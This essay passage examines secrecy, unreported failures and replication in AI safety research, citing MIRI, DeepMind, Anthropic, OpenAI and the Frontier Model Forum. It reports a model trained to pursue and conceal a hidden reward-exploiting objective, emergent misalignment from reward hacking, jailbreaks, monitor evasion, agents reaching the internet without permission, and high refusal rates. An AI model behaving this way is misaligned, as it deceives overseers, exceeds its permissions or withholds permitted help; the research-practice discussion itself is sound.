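Nobody could tell from this which ideas failed. A full account would have described each alternative to gradient descent that MIRI tried, the simplest task that alternative couldn't handle, and what the staff thought had gone wrong. A researcher with a similar idea could then have checked whether MIRI had already tried it. Readers might also have answered the question that Soares couldn't, since people who haven't spent three years on a theory sometimes see its flaws more easily.

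A critic later complained online that, for some areas of research, nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried or how it had turned out, so nobody could check its conclusions or learn from its mistakes. The critic also suspected that people were holding back unusual ideas because they assumed MIRI had already tried them, failed and never written it up. If so, the silence leads some researchers to repeat dead ends unknowingly and others to abandon ideas that nobody has tested.

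MIRI does not appear to have published a technical account since. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had kept supporting the 2017 research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. It also wrote a good deal in those years, but it described this as writing up its background views. The employee who joined the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser gave a verdict on the later research push but no technical explanation. The employee said that fear of speeding up AI wasn't why MIRI published no exhaustive list of its outputs. That fear may still explain why MIRI has not released technical details, but it can't excuse the lack of even an outline.

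The loss from MIRI's unreported failures may still be small. Few people outside MIRI were trying to build a replacement for gradient descent from scratch, and those who were might have had quite different theories. An unreported failure wastes the most work when many people will think of the same idea, and MIRI's ideas were unusual.

### Reasons not to report a failure

Writing up a failure takes time that the team could spend on something more promising. MIRI explicitly weighed trying to rescue its project against looking for better plans, and the same trade-off applies to documenting it. But a write-up can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to help anyone. If it takes two researcher-months and could save another team 12, it is worthwhile if the chance of that is more than 1 in 6. For a note that takes one working day, the chance only needs to be more than about 1 in 240.

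Failed attempts become harder to write up as time passes. Some of the people on MIRI's project left when the institute changed direction, and each departure makes it harder to reconstruct what happened. A team that waits several years may have to repeat experiments to remember why they failed. Keeping brief notes during the work reduces this risk, and the team can publish them with little extra effort.

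A report can also discourage people too much. Suppose readers know only that an attempt failed, and think it equally likely that it had a 90 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of succeeding if the direction was sound. On the earlier figures, another attempt of the same quality is worth about 11 researcher-months to them, just under the 12 it takes. They will not make one, even if the first attempt was the weaker kind and trying again would be worthwhile. A respected team's failure may discourage people even more, because readers will tend to assume that the team did the job well. In Zollman's model of scientific communities, discouraging results can make a group abandon a good method permanently.

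More detail would help readers judge a failed attempt, but it takes time to write. A short note can give readers most of what they need if the team is frank about how good its test was. For example, the team might write that two people worked on the idea for six months, that they tried it only on small models, and that they think they would have missed a real effect about half the time. Such an estimate is rough, and people may overrate their own work, but it is more useful to a reader than ten pages of results without one.

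The hazard objection is more difficult to answer, because the details that show how good a test was may also make a method dangerous. MIRI was looking for something as broadly applicable as gradient descent. A version that was no easier to align could still have been a powerful new way to train AI, and in that case silence would have been reasonable. Silence is harder to defend if nothing MIRI built could learn anything useful, though Soares might still have worried that someone else would fix the method. But MIRI could have said, without describing the method, how far the best version got and which of his three explanations its staff found most convincing.

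A company that explains exactly how its monitoring missed a model's misbehaviour may teach people how to evade other companies' monitoring. It could tell the other developers first and publish after they've had time to fix the gap. Most failures don't need this precaution, because reporting that a technique had no effect does very little to help an attacker.

### Where researchers can publish failures

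One of the best-known failures of 2025 came from Google DeepMind, which had been restricting its researchers' papers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue that also includes failed work, lists a DeepMind report titled "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research". Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are tools meant to break up the activity inside a neural network into parts people can understand. The DeepMind team reported that SAEs had done poorly on practical tasks and that it was making research on them a lower priority.

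The team released this as a progress update, so it didn't have to turn disappointing results into a conference paper. Since the method was popular, readers were probably planning similar experiments. The team shared its evidence along with its decision, which let other groups judge whether the tests were good enough to justify giving up on SAEs for their own purposes.

The Alignment Journal, a formal venue that opened in 2026, says that negative results are in scope and that it wants more of them. It will consider impossibility proofs, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalise an idea that "failed for an articulable reason". The journal began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. When its managing editors, MacKinlay and Riedel, announced the project in *An alignment journal coming soon*,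 they also planned to pay reviewers.

The journal will probably miss most everyday failures, though. It is meant for claims that would still matter without "any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", and it usually rejects training techniques judged mainly by performance. A team that tried a safety technique on three models and saw no improvement would need a broader theoretical point to be published. The journal also didn't plan to accept replications of experiments at launch. When a reader suggested accepting papers based on their experimental design, before the results were known, an organiser replied that this was a low priority because theoretical work seemed less prone to publication bias. That may be true of theory, but it leaves experimental work more exposed to that bias.

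*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes that researchers submit their plans to a database before starting. A linked journal that welcomes negative and neutral results would ideally guarantee to publish whatever they found. Even without the journal, a public database would show that an attempt had taken place, so an outsider could ask the team what happened. In the lorcainide case, reviewers in the late 1980s could have found the trial this way, long after the team had forgotten it. A database would help less with secret projects, because an organisation that won't say what it is working on won't register its plans.

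A report on MIRI's project would have trouble getting into the Alignment Journal even if MIRI disclosed everything. The journal asks for an explanation of why an attempt failed, and in 2020 Soares had three possible explanations and no way to choose between them. MIRI could publish a plain account on its own website without settling on one.

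## Accidental rediscovery compared with planned replication

Whether rediscovery looks useful depends on what people compare it with. Its defenders compare it with having no second finding, while critics compare it with the company publishing its result and someone then repeating the work on purpose.

In the running example of a method for detecting hidden reasoning, the outsiders spend 12 researcher-months on rediscovery, but could have read and adapted a published version in one. If repeating the company's experiments from scratch on other models took another four, confirmation would take five researcher-months instead of 12. Someone would also be certain to compare the two results, since that is the purpose of a planned replication, whereas after a rediscovery nobody can compare them unless the company discloses its own.

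| What happens once the company has the method | Outsiders' work (researcher-months) | Results the public can compare |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps it, and nobody finds it again | 0 | None |
| The company keeps it, and outsiders rediscover it | 12 | One, or two if the company later discloses its own |
| The company publishes, and nobody repeats the work | 1 | One |
| The company publishes, and outsiders repeat the work | 5 | Two |

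Defenders compare the second row with the first, which suits outsiders choosing a project. Critics compare the second row with the fourth, which suits anyone judging the company's decision to withhold.

Defenders can reply that the fourth row is unrealistic because hardly anyone funds or rewards planned replication. The real alternative to secrecy would then be the third row, which is no worse than the second for judging whether the method works, since both rows give the public one reported success (63 per cent confidence, on the earlier figures). Publication also gets the method to other developers 16 months sooner, with 11 fewer researcher-months of work.

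Secrecy therefore produces more confirmed results than publication only if *r* × *d* is greater than *p*, where *r* is the chance that outsiders rediscover a withheld result and publish it, *d* is the chance that the company then discloses its own, and *p* is the chance that someone repeats a published result. This condition is fairly demanding. If outsiders rediscover and publish half of what companies withhold, and companies then disclose their own results a tenth of the time, *r* × *d* is 5 per cent. Publication then produces more confirmed results as long as people repeat more than one published result in twenty.

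### How often anyone repeats a safety result

There is little direct evidence about *p*. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 27.8 per cent, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. Navaie coded all ten papers alone and plans a larger study with a second coder.

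The pilot probably makes replication look rarer than it is. A paper can hardly cite a replication done after it appears, so Navaie measured how many papers already had outside confirmation by the time they were finished. Researchers do sometimes repeat well-known results later. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) retested emergent misalignment on more models and with a broader set of questions. The original experimenters had relied on eight questions, which they chose afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior". The retest also compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the bad examples from the damage any fine-tuning can do.

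Replicators can sometimes work around missing details. Anthropic had reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in its real training systems went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Outsiders don't have those systems, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute looked for the effect elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that they found some of it. They released their code and some of the models, so a third team could build on their work.

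Less famous papers seem to get less attention. zroe1, a researcher who posts on LessWrong, had trouble reproducing several well-received safety papers. One turned out to be "mostly false", and its good statistics depended on a very specific way of testing. zroe1 didn't name the paper, so readers can't check this, but other researchers replied that they had seen similar problems. zroe1 estimated that a junior person would need 10 to 25 hours to find out how solid a paper was, and that a small team could check most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year. One reader tentatively offered to donate at least half of that.

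Twenty-five hours is about a sixth of a researcher-month, far less than the four researcher-months in the example. It is probably enough to check a paper that comes with working code, but not to rebuild a complicated method on new models. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a proposal for a dedicated replication team, warns that computing alone could cost thousands of dollars even for a minimal replication. The team planned to start each replication from scratch, following the paper as written. It expected most papers to hold up with at most a couple of very minor issues, and thought influential papers were rarely simply wrong.

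A sceptical reader of the proposal asked for a case in which an early replication would have saved other researchers' time. The reply cited an older Redwood Research paper on adversarial training, parts of which the Redwood team has said were misleading. One example doesn't establish that the field loses much from a lack of replication, but cases may be hard to find because so few people have looked.

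Another reader suggested that AI companies already replicate the techniques they consider adopting, since they have to test them first. The proposal's author doubted this, but added that outsiders wouldn't benefit from such tests because the companies don't publish them. A replication can itself be a withheld result. If three companies privately test a published technique and find that it fails, university groups may keep building on it for years.

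Withholding also makes planned replication harder. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the safety claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. For example, a company may report that outside testers found no dangerous help with building weapons, but companies almost never publish the testing protocol or the reasons for the threshold, and without these nobody can repeat the test. People who defend secrecy because published work is rarely replicated are therefore relying partly on a problem that secrecy causes.

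Funders could also fix the shortage of replications. Navaie suggests that they set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for teams that propose credible ways to refute prominent claims. A lottery would choose some claims for independent checking, so that a company couldn't shield its strongest claims by presenting them as less important. Navaie also wants conferences and regulators to impose such requirements on everyone, because a company that accepted hostile checks by itself would carry a burden its competitors avoided. In the example, the seven researcher-months that publication saves would let outsiders read and repeat a second published result, with two of them left over.

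### Hiding the answer on purpose

An organiser can hide a known result from a second team until it finishes its work, so that the team can't adjust that work to match the result.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They deliberately gave a language model a bad objective. First they trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases. It began to exploit the others too, without having been rewarded for it, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim.

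Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then had three days to investigate the model. Three of them had its weights (the numbers inside the network) and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read its replies. Only the first three teams found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in ways that exposed the objective, and examining its internal activity with sparse autoencoders, the tools that had disappointed DeepMind's team on other tasks. Marks and colleagues later tested eight auditing techniques without hiding the answer, to see what each was good for.

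The organisers learned several things they couldn't have learned from a chance rediscovery. They knew the right answer, so they could check whether each team was right as well as whether the teams agreed. They also knew how many teams had tried, so the fourth team's failure was on record. That failure suggested that auditors need more than the ability to talk to a model, though one team is too few to be sure. The teams could also learn what they had missed, which people working on a withheld problem can't do.

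The experiment was easier than real research in one respect, because the teams knew there was something to find. The three successful teams' agreement was also less independent than their varied methods suggest, because all three could read the same training data, including the invented documents about biases.

Someone could test the method for detecting hidden reasoning in much the same way. The company would give the outsiders its method and a set of models, only some of which had learned to hide their reasoning, and the outsiders would try to identify those. This need not take longer than the four researcher-months of an ordinary repeat.

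Getting a fresh approach to the problem takes more work, because the outsiders have to start without seeing the method or the results. If the two of them each spent one month on the problem before opening the paper, the total would rise from five researcher-months to seven. If they each spent three months, it would rise to 11, almost as much as rediscovery takes. A funder would have to value a new approach highly to pay for that. But the funder could choose the problems where a new approach seemed most valuable, whereas secrecy imposes the extra work on whoever happens to start.

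### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Two organisations may also approach a problem differently just because they have different habits. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results together in August. Each relaxed some safeguards on its own models to allow the tests.

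Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. In its half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models kept to their developers' instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

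OpenAI wrote that it had already found internally that its reasoning models tended to do best, and that "this external validation reinforces" those findings. A rediscovery can also make a company more confident in findings it keeps private. But OpenAI made the match public, so outsiders could become more confident too. Anthropic also tested for things OpenAI had given less priority, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. Defenders of rediscovery hope for this kind of variety in testing, and the two companies got it while sharing their results.

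OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions from the comparison. One of its tests reused conversations that people had written to defeat OpenAI's own models. The Claude models did slightly better than o3, but they may have had weaknesses that those conversations didn't cover. In a jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. A company that kept its scores private might have had less reason to look for such mistakes. The exercise also covered only released models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

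### Many teams with the same data

When an organiser gives many teams the same question, their disagreements become visible along with their agreements. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau et al., 2022) describes how 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A little over half of the teams' estimates showed no statistically significant effect, a quarter showed a significant negative effect, and 17 per cent showed a significant positive one. Of the teams' 89 overall conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data couldn't test it. Neither the researchers' expertise nor their earlier opinions explained the differences.

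Someone who heard about only two of the 23 conclusions that supported the hypothesis might have thought independent teams had confirmed it. Rediscoveries that happen to match can mislead readers in the same way.

Disagreement isn't always so severe. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel and colleagues had at least five analysts independently reanalyse one claim from each of 100 published studies. They report that 74 per cent of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. Like Breznau's teams, these analysts all used the original data, so any error in it would have misled all of them. AI safety researchers could avoid this problem by having each team generate its own data from a different model.

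A single team's error bars leave out the variation between teams. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites an experiment in which 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses on shared data, and the spread between teams was comparable to the statistical uncertainty within any one analysis. If the two are equal and independent, the total uncertainty is √2 times what one team reports, or about 41 per cent larger.

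Studies with dozens of human teams are too expensive for most research groups, but AI agents may make them affordable. *When AI Analysts Disagree* had agents work separately, then review one another's reports, and finally see the five top-rated ones. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The agents disagreed about as much as human teams do, so they hadn't converged on one standard analysis. However, they tried a narrower range of methods, and would presumably miss any problem that only the neglected methods reveal. An organiser could use agents for a cheap first round and pay a few people to try the methods the agents left out.

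### Between secrecy and publication

Organisations that won't publish immediately can still avoid some of the loss, most simply by publishing after a fixed delay. If the company in the example releases its method after six months, the outsiders, who start after a year, can read the paper instead of repeating the work. The other three developers get the method six months late instead of 16, so they release between four and five models without it instead of 12. By the earlier formula, the total loss falls from 35 researcher-months to nine. The company still has six months to use its advantage or prepare for misuse.

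The delay saves labour only if it ends before outsiders get far into the same problem, which for popular topics may mean within weeks. The company must also keep to the date, which is easier to insist on if it is public. Navaie's version of delayed release requires an organisation to announce straight away that it is withholding something and why, and to say when it will reconsider.

An organisation can also name the topic without giving the result. An outsider who learns that a company has an unpublished way of detecting hidden reasoning can ask about it, wait or choose another problem. Navaie proposes a public log for this purpose. Each entry would list the kinds of material withheld, the level of restriction, its review date and the names of the people who approved it. Before approving a restriction, they would have to state who could misuse the material, how much harm that could do, and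 whether a partial release would be safe. If someone challenged the decision, a second committee with at least half new members would review it.

A log entry may still reveal too much, since an organisation's interest in a technique can draw attention to it, as Conjecture feared. If a respected company logs a result on a topic, others may also avoid the topic without good reason, even though the result is poor. A company might exploit this by listing topics it has barely studied. The entry would be more useful if it also stated whether the approach had worked and how thoroughly it was tested.

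A third possibility is a sealed record that proves what its owner knew and when. In 1610 Galileo circulated a scrambled Latin sentence stating that Saturn appeared to be triple. Johannes Kepler tried to unscramble it and got a message about two moons of Mars. Galileo later revealed the solution, and nobody could accuse him of having made the claim after the fact.

A company can now do this by publishing a hash of its report, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It should add random text to the report first, or people could guess a short conclusion and check whether their guess produces the same hash. If outsiders later publish the same result, the company can release the report and the random text, and everyone can see that the two findings match. Navaie recommends hashes for a related purpose, to show that nobody has changed files after their release.

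A sealed record therefore preserves the benefit of a blind comparison, but the outsiders still spend 12 researcher-months and the other developers still wait. Companies would also be tempted to open only the records that make them look right. To prevent this, they would have to commit to opening every record by a set date, including those that conflict with outsiders' findings.

Finally, an organisation can share a result with a limited group. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that when public release would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors should examine the evidence, and the public should get a summary of the methods and results. A claim that passed this review would count as strong but qualified evidence. If a company couldn't share the evidence even in confidence, it could still mention the claim as background, but it couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe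 to release.

Sharing a result confidentially within a group can produce a real replication without making a dangerous method public. It does little for researchers outside the group, though a published summary might alert them that the work exists. Each new member also increases the chance of a leak and can no longer test the result without knowing the answer.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

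The largest closed group of this kind is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by the AI industry. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to a US congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information about advanced AI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting training data. The second is threats, such as the people who try to break into models and the methods they use. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously.

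These categories leave out much of what safety researchers withhold. The agreement mainly concerns dangers, so a company could use it to report a jailbreak it discovered. But researchers duplicate a lot of work on methods, and no category obviously covers a way of supervising models that failed after a year of work, or a better method for detecting hidden reasoning.

Outsiders know little about how much the members share. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reported that they had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. The update gave no count of reports and no example of a company changing a model because of one. The AI Report's *Frontier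 AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* links the Forum to an effort to stop competitors from training cheap models on the answers of expensive ones, which the update doesn't mention. If this is right, members also cooperate where they share a commercial interest.

The breach of Hugging Face is an indirect test of the Forum's sharing agreement. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission, which seems to fit the Forum's category for models that act autonomously. Yet Anthropic began reviewing its own test runs only after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. Either no warning went through the Forum, or one did and it didn't prompt Anthropic to search. A sharing agreement can't help much if the people who see a warning sign don't realise they should share it.

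Legal worries may also keep companies from sharing information. Competitors who do so risk breaking antitrust law, and the Frontier Model Forum says its procedures are designed to prevent this and to protect members' intellectual property. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer protections for companies that share responsibly. It also described how a developer might voluntarily tell a government agency about preliminary findings from its own testing.

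The Forum plans to try sharing with organisations that aren't members, starting with other companies that build advanced models. It also hopes to give the wider safety community some tools that are too sensitive to publish. Until it does, a university group that wants to know whether a member company has already solved the problem it is working on will have to ask someone at the company, who may not be allowed to answer.
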